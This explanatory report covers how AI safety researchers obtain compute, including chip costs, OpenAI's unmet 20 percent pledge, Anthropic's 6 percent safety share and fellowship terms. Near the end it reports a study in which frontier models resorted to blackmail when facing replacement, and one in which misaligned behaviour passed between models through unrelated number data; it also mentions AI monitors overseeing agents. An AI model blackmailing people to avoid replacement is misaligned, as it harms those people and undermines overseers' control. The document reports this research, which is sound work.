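# Access to AI Compute for Safety Research Without Treaties

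## What safety researchers need compute for, and who controls it

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some of it needs only pen and paper, but much of it consists of experiments that need compute, the processing capacity used to train, run or study AI models. A few companies own a large part of the world's compute, and a few companies, including some of the same ones, control the most capable models. No international agreement sets aside either compute or models for safety researchers. They get access by taking a job at an AI company, by winning a fellowship, credits or a grant, by using a charity's or a government's machines, or by contracting to evaluate a company's models.

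### Compute and its units

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, chips work through a huge body of text and adjust the weights slightly at each step. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights unchanged to produce output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training eventually ends, while the cost of running a model grows with use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

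The usual unit for a research allocation is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. Ten chips for a hundred hours and a hundred chips for ten hours both come to 1,000 GPU-hours, but they are not interchangeable because the largest models do not fit in the memory of ten chips. Chips also differ, so analysts convert newer ones into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. In late 2026 S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips in dollars per GPU-hour, with separate figures for on-demand rental and for cheaper rental that the provider may interrupt.

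A researcher without chips can rent some or get credits for a hosted model. On a rented chip, the researcher can load a model, inspect its internals, change it and keep the result. Credits are a prepaid right to use a provider's service up to a stated value. With credits for a hosted model, the researcher sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, while the company keeps the weights.

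### Four kinds of safety work

How much this difference matters depends on the research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, surveyed the literature and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that lack of access to relevant models often limited the work, and that the kind of access required varied greatly between research areas. The rough sizes below come from simple arithmetic on model size.

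Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between input and output. They record the model's intermediate numbers (activations), look for patterns that match a concept or a plan, and then alter those numbers to see whether the behaviour changes. Credits for a hosted model are nearly useless to them, because the provider returns only text. They need the weights, or a special interface that exposes the activations. The work takes few chips by industry standards. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model barely fits on two chips and fits comfortably on four. Storage can be a bigger problem. If the model represents each token as 8,192 numbers per layer, a billion tokens of text yield about 16 terabytes of activations from one layer alone. Researchers can do nearly all of this on open-weight models,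 whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but they can't learn from those models whether the strongest closed models look the same inside.

Experiments that train a model require permission to change its weights and more memory than running it does. For example, to find out whether safety training removes a bad behavior or only hides it, a researcher can train a model to have the behavior, apply the safety training, and test what remains. Common training methods keep about 16 bytes for each weight, so a small model with 8 billion weights takes 128 gigabytes before any data is loaded, compared with 16 gigabytes to run it. Methods that use less memory freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, so training a model this size fits on a single chip.

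Training a model from scratch takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, by the standard rule of thumb. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 160 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, so an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 5,300 hours for a single run. A convincing experiment needs several runs, with different random starting points and a control group. Open-weight models work well for experiments that start from a finished model, but only a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level) can run the same test on its own full-scale training process.

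Dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm a model could do if misused or acting on its own, such as breaking into a computer network. The evaluator only has to run the model, so credits can be enough. The cost depends on how long the tasks are. Running 100 tasks ten times each, at two million tokens per attempt, would use two billion tokens and cost 20,000 dollars at an illustrative price of ten dollars per million. But the evaluator needs access to the specific model being assessed, because results from an open-weight substitute reveal little about a closed model. The most useful test comes before release, when customers cannot yet buy access. The evaluator may also need a version without the usual refusals, which make it hard to tell whether a model is unable to help or just declining. Companies choose which of several levels of access to grant evaluators.

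The fourth kind of work uses AI models to oversee other AI models. A monitor might check everything an AI agent does and flag suspicious steps, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. These experiments run at least two models at once, and the cost grows with the amount of work being supervised. A first version needs only credits. Training a better monitor requires model weights or a company's fine-tuning service. Studying whether a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions requires access to the full reasoning, but several companies show customers only a summary. Researchers can use a weak open-weight model supervising a stronger one to simulate a human supervising a more capable system, but this can't establish whether the results carry over to the most capable systems.

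*AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, from Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds such work, assumes that open models have improved so much that researchers no longer need closed ones and lack only compute. This is roughly true for interpretability and small training experiments. It does not hold for evaluation, where the closed model is itself the thing under study, and it is doubtful for oversight. So researchers are short of both chips and access to unreleased models, and money relieves only the shortage of chips because there is no market for access to unreleased models.

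### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the most careful public figures, though Epoch calls its estimates for individual developers tentative. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were already running in data centres. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 percent of those running. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta were the five best-supplied developers, and together they probably used less than half of the world total.

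Shares of AI compute differ depending on whether they are counted by owner or by user. Google owns around a quarter of all AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but both use much of it for other things, such as recommending videos or, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Foresight Institute puts the share of five unnamed companies at 71 percent and gives no source. That figure is compatible with Epoch's if it measures ownership, since the big cloud companies own many chips that others use.

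More than half of the world's AI compute lies outside the top five laboratories, and much of it is for rent, which is fairly good news for a safety researcher who wants eight chips. The trend is less favorable, since OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025 while the world's grew threefold. In a simple projection, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and that their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch doubts that growth at this pace can last, because it would soon require investment that only a transformed economy could supply.

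Safety researchers inside a frontier developer also have to compete for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three uses that compete for the same machines: serving customers, capability research (work meant to make models more powerful or efficient) and safety research. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, according to Gan, who cites the registration statement the company filed before selling shares to the public. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the company does not disclose how it decides the split. Even if it did, outsiders would struggle to check the safety share. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that legitimate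 safety work can also make models more capable, a side effect economists call spillover.

### What 15,000 dollars a month keeps running

One company fellowship provides each researcher with $15,000 a month for compute. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals from smaller cloud companies averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026, while advertised rates that week had a provisional median of $3.53. Some list prices for individual providers, compiled by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, are much higher. At $2.74 an hour, $15,000 buys about 5,470 GPU-hours a month, enough to run about 7.5 chips day and night (5,470 ÷ 730 hours in a month).

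| Price for one H100 | Dollars per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 15,000 dollars | Chips running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | 5,470 | 7.5 |
| Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | 4,250 | 5.8 |
| Amazon, on demand (IntuitionLabs) | 6.88 | 2,180 | 3.0 |
| Microsoft, on demand (IntuitionLabs) | 12.29 | 1,220 | 1.7 |

The series measure different things, so the table gives a range rather than a ranking. At the best price, the researcher can afford almost one standard eight-chip server. That is plenty for interpretability work on a 70-billion-weight model, and just enough to do the from-scratch training run described above once a month without a control group.

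Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was 5.56 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing that Gan cites. That is about 1.85 billion a month, or about 124,000 times the fellow's budget. At 2.74 dollars an hour, it would rent roughly 930,000 H100s, the same order of magnitude as Epoch's estimate of a million or more at the end of 2025. The expense is rising quickly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* gives 8.945 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves about 3.4 billion for the first quarter.

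The ratio of 124,000 overstates the insider's advantage, however, because it compares one person with a whole company and counts the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of the first-half bill. Applying that share to the second quarter lowers the ratio to about 80,000. If a hypothetical thousand researchers split that compute evenly, each would have around 80 times what the fellow has. Insiders also work with models the fellow may never see.

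### Ways of rationing a scarce machine

Employment is the simplest way to decide who gets compute. A company gives its staff chips and models for their work, so it effectively chooses who gets access when it hires. University affiliation works similarly for many public computers, at a much smaller scale. Employees can often start work without writing a proposal, but they lose access when they leave, and their employer chooses the research questions.

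Peer review gives outsiders a way to get compute. Applicants describe a project, experts rank the proposals against stated criteria, and the best ones get computing time or money. This suits a public body that must explain its choices. But it takes weeks or months, and reviewers have to judge in advance which experiments will prove worthwhile, which is hard when last year's model may already be out of date.

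Anyone with money can skip the queue and pay the market price, but in 2026 prices have been changing faster than grants. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable) reports an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the newer H200. A grant fixed in dollars in January would by then have rented 26 percent fewer H100s, or 62 percent fewer H200s. Small buyers also tend to pay more per chip. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen) relays an industry report that SpaceX had charged small customers $15 or more per hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then cut the price to between $10 and $12, closer to the bulk rates of Anthropic and Google.

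Compute is sometimes unavailable even to those who can pay for it. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in September 2026 a prospective tenant offered 100,000 yuan per server per month for a three-month lease, when batches were renting for 85,000, and found nothing available. This is a single case in one regional market, but a typical research project also needs a short lease on a few machines.

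The last method is the owner's discretion, and the other methods depend on it more often than they appear to. Even Anthropic is affected. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that the company told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. Access to closed models normally depends on the owner's discretion. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the evaluation organisation METR, describes a risk assessment in which METR had to tie each question to a specific danger, and companies could remove whatever they did not want published. Companies may have sound reasons for such limits, since they have trade secrets and security to protect, but researchers have no rule to appeal to.

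### Allocation by treaty

A treaty would replace the owner's discretion with a rule that governments had agreed on. They might count the large stocks of chips, reserve a share for safety research, have a joint body choose the projects, and inspect data centres for compliance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute suits this better than data or algorithms do: authorities can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular users, and very few firms produce it. The fullest recent sketch of such a treaty is Plan A, a US–China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan reports that it includes a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. Under a further provision, described in Planned Obsolescence, anyone could run roughly any experiment that any AI researcher can run, while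 the weights stayed locked away. Planned Obsolescence concedes that this would eliminate nearly all of the companies' intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. No such treaty exists, and Gan notes that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies reached with the White House in September 2026 sets aside no compute for safety research.

### Three tests for an arrangement

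Without a treaty, access to compute depends on how well the existing arrangements work. Three tests help to judge them, and each has signs that an outsider can check.

Compute allocation is legitimate when the people affected have reason to accept who allocates the compute, by what rules, and with what accountability. The signs of legitimacy are published criteria, named decision-makers, reasons for refusals, and some form of appeal. An arrangement can have only some of these. Foresight Institute, for instance, publishes its criteria and explains that it reviews proposals in-house before sending strong ones to technical advisers, but it gives rejected applicants no individual feedback.

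Speed should be measured in days from when a researcher needs compute to when they first use it. Counting from the need rather than the request matters for programmes that accept applications once a year. Foresight's review takes about three months from the deadline, so a researcher who has an idea the day after a deadline waits far longer. After an award, the researcher may still have to wait for their institution to approve a contract or a security review. A rented chip can be ready the same afternoon if one is available.

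Durability is whether access survives changes of budget, management, government or commercial interest. It depends on how long the commitment lasts, who can revoke it, and how much notice they must give. The size of a commitment alone gives little protection. Anthropic has committed up to 120.5 billion dollars for SpaceX's computing resources through 2029, yet Sen reported that Musk described the agreements as fairly short-term and open to termination by either side. Foresight Institute argues for small clusters that researchers own, because a provider can raise its prices or decide that the chips would be better used elsewhere. Ownership removes that risk, but the owner has to pay for electricity and repairs, and the hardware falls further behind with each new generation of chips.

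## Compute reserved inside AI companies: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and Anthropic's measured share

Safety researchers at a frontier developer don't have to apply for compute or rent it, but their employer still decides how many chips they get. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to one branch of safety research. Anthropic made no such promise, but in September 2026 it published an estimate of safety research's share of compute during one week, which was 6 percent. OpenAI's pledge probably amounted to fewer chips than Anthropic's 6 percent, even though the percentage was more than three times as high.

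### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike argued that current alignment methods would fail on a system much smarter than humans because those methods rely on human supervision. OpenAI set up a team, Superalignment, to solve the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, which is probably why OpenAI pledged compute rather than money or staff.

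OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "To date" limits the pledge to a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. "Secured" could mean only the chips already running, or it could include chips under contract, and the announcement gave no number for either. It also gave no schedule for providing the compute within the four years. The compute was meant for any work on the problem, including work outside the new team, since OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

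According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike commented on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The comment omits the words "secured to date", and some readers took it to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have.

### What the fifth was worth

A reserve of fixed size becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as the total grows. If the total multiplies by *g* each year, a reserve that starts at 20 percent is 20 ÷ *g*ᵗ percent of the total after *t* years. If compute triples each year, the reserve falls to 20 ÷ 9, or about 2 percent, after two years. OpenAI's compute grew faster, roughly fourfold a year through 2025.

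| Years after the pledge | Reserve as a share of the stock, if the stock triples yearly | If it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips, which was 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. The true base may have been smaller, because OpenAI had fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, or larger, because "secured" may have included chips that had not yet arrived.

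The missing schedule matters about as much as the growth in compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or a percent or two for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If the July 2023 stock supplies 100 units of computing a year, 20 percent every year comes to 80 units over the four years, and 5 percent every year comes to 20. If OpenAI's compute tripled annually, it would supply 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units over the same period. The pledge would then amount to 2 percent of four years' compute on the 20 percent schedule and half a percent on the 5 percent schedule. On the back-loaded schedule, OpenAI could meet the pledge even if it gave the problem almost no compute until the summer of 2026.

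### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers at OpenAI can request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budgets, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

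The four-year promise therefore depended on decisions that managers remade every three months, and on Sutskever's standing in the company. In November 2023 Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then had more trouble getting compute, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the written pledge alone did little for the team.

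In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

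This evidence is fairly strong that there was a shortage, but weaker on its exact size. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and would change the agreements. Leike spoke under his own name but gave no percentage.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models then under development than on theoretical work about future ones, and Kahn reports no figure for compute in their reply. OpenAI also said it had merged the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this defence but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether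 the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers may have more influence on the next model if they work beside the people training it, but the merger also eliminated the only group whose compute allocation anyone could compare with the pledge.

A more specific number appeared two years later, in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation the same day. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, and on the oldest hardware.

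Whether OpenAI fell short, and by how much, depends on what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of all the compute OpenAI had by mid-2024, the generous schedule would have required about 5 to 7 percent, so the team got less than half of what it was due. The modest schedule would have required only 1.3 to 1.7 percent, which OpenAI might just have met. If it is a share of the July 2023 stock, OpenAI could have kept its pledge only under the back-loaded schedule. In either case, the team got less computing than the percentage suggests, because its older chips did less work per hour.

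According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver the rest. A fifth of the compute it had in 2023 would now cost it very little.

### Anthropic's measured week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that the public should be able to track: how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its compute. For the third, Anthropic estimated its own use in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6 percent of its AI R&D compute went to safety work. In the R&D that AI agents drove, safety's share was about 12 percent.

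Several news reports misstated the second figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) all give it as safety's share of the compute behind AI-driven R&D. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12 percent as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, which would make the number irrelevant to safety. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, presents the two figures as a range, with 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". That replaces R&D compute with all compute, and monitoring is only one part of safety work.

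The gap between 6 and 12 percent may arise because large training runs use so many chips. If most of that compute falls outside the agent-driven category, safety makes up a larger share of what remains. The 12 percent would then be closer to a measure of how researchers and their agents spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for data on whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. At 12 percent, agents at Anthropic used about seven times as much compute on other R&D as on safety, though this doesn't show how much progress was made on either.

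One week is a small sample. A large training run lowers that week's safety share even if safety researchers keep all their chips, and a pause in training raises it. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to have outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor such metrics.

The 6 percent can be compared with OpenAI's pledge only if both are shares of the same thing. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, or at least 5.93 billion dollars. If this category roughly matches what Anthropic calls AI R&D, and if the July week was typical, safety work used about 4 percent of the company's total compute, worth some 59 million dollars a month. That would pay for nearly 4,000 of the 15,000-dollar monthly budgets described earlier, or rent about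 30,000 H100s at 2.74 dollars per GPU-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 4 percent of that is at least 40,000.

Both methods are crude, but both give estimates above the roughly 20,000 chips that OpenAI's pledge would have reserved if kept in full. A percentage of a growing stock gives researchers more compute than a much larger percentage of an old one, provided that the company keeps to it, which Anthropic has not promised to do with its 6 percent.

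### Deciding what counts as safety

Calculating a safety share requires assigning every chip-hour to a category. Infobae reports that Anthropic's safety category included alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Some jobs fit it easily. For example, training a model to misbehave to test whether a detector can detect the misbehavior serves little purpose besides safety research.

Some of the work in OpenAI's 2023 research plan is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. An automated researcher good enough to solve alignment problems would presumably be good at other AI research too. Methods for training a model on tasks that people find hard to grade would help keep it honest, but would also make it better at those tasks. OpenAI's announcement describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones,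 as a technique for aligning AI. The same technique also helped turn chatbots into products that people pay for.

Suppose a company spends 100 units of R&D compute, with 4 going to safety work, 6 to work that serves both safety and capabilities, and 90 to capability research. The safety share is 4 percent if the company leaves out the mixed work, 10 percent if it counts all of it, and 7 percent if it counts half. Even perfect records of chip use would not show which figure is right, because the figures differ only in how they count the mixed work.

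Anthropic describes its figures as conservative estimates, according to Business Today. This probably means that it tended to leave doubtful work out of the safety total, so the true share is 6 percent or somewhat more. In the invented example, that would mean reporting the 4. Counting conservatively is sensible for a company with an interest in looking safe, but outsiders still have to trust how the company sorts its work.

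A stricter approach is to define capabilities work rather than safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek a definition that could support limits on the compute companies spend on making AI more capable. It should hold up even when companies relabel their work to evade it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet both criteria but would also penalise safety research. They therefore exclude some narrow kinds of safety and product work, and when in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities research through. They largely ignore work that needs little compute. They acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy for their definition to track what really advances AI.

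This rule works for limiting capability research but is less suited to measuring safety effort. Much safety work consists of small jobs, so a definition that treats small jobs as negligible may miss a change that matters a great deal to the researchers involved.

Better records would at least make it possible to check how companies sort their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log all its compute in GPU-hours, with details of each job such as the kind of workload, the user, the chip type, the model and the data. The company would then weight the different chips, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is probably accurate enough for their purpose,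 since in their example capability R&D falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But if the error is in percentage points, it is as large as Anthropic's entire safety share, and an audit might be unable to distinguish a company that uses 6 percent of its compute for safety from one that uses almost none.

### One pool of chips

Anthropic's registration statement shows how little protection a safety share of compute has in the company's accounts. The company filed it on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Gan quotes the filing as calling the company's shared pool of compute "fungible", meaning that one unit can stand in for another. Tom's Hardware explains that the accounts record compute costs under three main lines: the cost of serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. None of these is specific to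 safety, so investors cannot see how R&D compute is split between safety and capability research.

With a shared pool, managers can move chips to a safety experiment they consider urgent without buying more, and researchers aren't limited to a small, aging cluster. But managers can take the chips back just as easily. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so a customer would probably pay for any chip-hour that safety research gives up.

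Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how tempting it is to move compute from safety research to customers. In the first half of 2026 the company earned 16.29 billion dollars in revenue and spent 2.38 billion on serving customers, or 6.80 dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. Six percent of its R&D compute bill for those months was about 356 million dollars. At the average rate, that compute would have brought in about 2.4 billion dollars serving customers. This overstates the loss, because an additional customer is probably worth less than the average one. Capability research also faces the same pressure. Still, a company about to sell shares to the public has an obvious reason to review how it uses its chips.

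The pool may also be less flexible than "fungible" suggests. Gan notes a warning in the same filing that the company could be left with poorly suited leased or dedicated infrastructure if its needs change. A promise of safety compute is worth less if it means machines nobody else wants, as the New Yorker's detail about old hardware suggests.

### Figures from the other developers

According to Business Today, Anthropic argues that other developers could regularly publish comparable measurements but admits that the industry has no standard method. Epoch AI estimates only total compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so its estimates can't show how the share each spends on safety compares with Anthropic's.

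For Google and Meta, even the total is unclear. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of the company's supply once its models' cloud traffic is included. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its chips for frontier AI and half to recommend posts and advertisements, and the balance has probably moved towards frontier AI since. Either company's safety share would therefore depend heavily on which chips it counted in the total. xAI's compute is easier to estimate because most of it was in two known data centres at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total is the best documented of the four because the company has published the power capacity of its data centres, but those figures don't show what happened to the 20 percent it promised for safety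 research.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, verified by independent auditors, that separate the compute used for AI R&D, safety R&D and outside customers. Lifland argues that the reports need to cover compute broadly, because a company under restrictions could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic's 6 percent covers only R&D compute, so it falls short of this proposal even if the estimate is exactly right. Outsiders can sometimes get access to a company's internal data. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes a review by METR, though that review concerned the speed of progress and Anthropic redacted much of it.

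### Is compute the right thing to count?

Anthropic concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety. Some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, and safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A lab could therefore employ the best alignment researchers and still report a tiny share, or report a large share because its experiments were wasteful.

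At 20,000 H100s, OpenAI's pledge would have provided 800 chips, day and night, for each of the roughly 25 people on the team in May 2024, compared with the 7.5 that an outside fellow can rent with 15,000 dollars a month. It's hard to see how such a small group could have used them all well from the first day. OpenAI had planned for a larger effort, with many teams and eventually automated researchers, so a slow start could have been reasonable.

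But the team complained that managers refused specific requests while its total was still far below the promised amount. A share can be low because researchers turned down chips they didn't need or because they couldn't get chips, and only a record of requests and refusals would show which. It would therefore be useful to report the compute share alongside how many GPU-hours safety staff requested, how many they received, and how long they waited. A company that already budgets compute every quarter presumably has most of this data.

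The objection about human expertise is also getting weaker. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the model could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising. When agents write the code and run the experiments, companies buy compute for work they used to pay staff to do, so a safety group without chips lacks labor as well as equipment.

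The share is a poor way to rank companies, at least until they agree on what to count, but it is more informative about one company over time. If Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same labels and its share falls from 6 percent to 3 while the backlog of safety experiments grows, the argument about human expertise will explain very little of the drop.

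## Company fellowships and research credits for outsiders

Some AI companies support outside researchers, who aren't entitled to use the pools of chips that staff share. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a fellowship that pays fellows for several months and covers their compute, and each gives about $1,000 in credits to researchers who apply. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models and runs a service for training them, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits. None of the five programmes includes guaranteed access to the unreleased models that staff use.

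### The terms side by side

The two fellowships pay about the same. Anthropic offered fellows starting in 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week and now lists about $15,000 a month for compute. OpenAI announced its fellowship in April 2026 without giving an amount, but Scholars World, a scholarship website that reposted the application details, lists the same weekly stipend and up to about $15,000 a month for compute. Stipend and compute together come to about $127,000 over Anthropic's four months and could reach $150,000 over OpenAI's nearly five.

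Researchers use the credits through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a hosted model. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* list the terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) is the full legal contract for the larger grants.

| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic credits | OpenAI credits | Thinking Machines grants |
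|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $3,850 a week; about $15,000 a month for compute | $3,850 a week; up to about $15,000 a month for compute | $1,000, rarely more | Up to $1,000 | Up to $50,000 in credits |
| Length | 4 months, sometimes longer | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Not stated | 12 months, no extension | Up to 6 months of support; credits last 12 months |
| Who selects | Anthropic, with a non-profit recruiter | OpenAI, after interviews with mentors | Anthropic, monthly | OpenAI, quarterly | The company, at its sole discretion |
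| Eligibility | Fluent Python; right to work in the US, UK or Canada; no PhD needed | Research ability and references; no PhD needed; some visa help | Safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority; supported countries | Affiliation with a university, research body or non-profit; supported countries | Adults who work for neither a government nor the company; sanctions rules apply |
| Model access | Mainly open-weight models and public APIs | API credits; no internal systems | Standard public models; no fine-tuning | Any public model | Hosted training of open-weight models |
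| Publication | A public output is the aim | Paper, benchmark or dataset expected | No rule stated | Welcome; no prior approval asked | Open licence; company approval for work that uses its materials or names it |
| Grounds for withdrawal | None in the public posting | None in the announcement | Breach of usage policy | Breach of usage policy, with an appeal | Any breach of the terms |

Anthropic's work-permit rule comes from its January 2026 posting, so later cohorts may face different conditions. The missing information on withdrawal doesn't mean that a fellow's funding is secure. Fellows presumably sign a contract, but neither company publishes its contracts, so applicants can't compare them.

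### Mentors, but no internal systems

OpenAI's fellows receive API credits and other resources but no access to internal systems. They can test models available to any customer or download open-weight models and study their internals, but they can't follow one of OpenAI's own models through training. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with external tools. A fellowship therefore meets much of a researcher's need for funding but barely narrows the model access gap, the difference between what staff and outsiders may do with a company's models.

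Outsiders can still do serious work with designs that don't depend on a secret model, as two projects by Anthropic's fellows show. In one, fellows trained a "teacher" model to favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to favour owls too, although the numbers were unrelated to owls. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student shared the same base model. In the other, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers turned to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

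The mentors are harder to replace than the money, because they can tell someone new to the field which experiments have already failed. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Scholars World lists 16 possible mentors at OpenAI.

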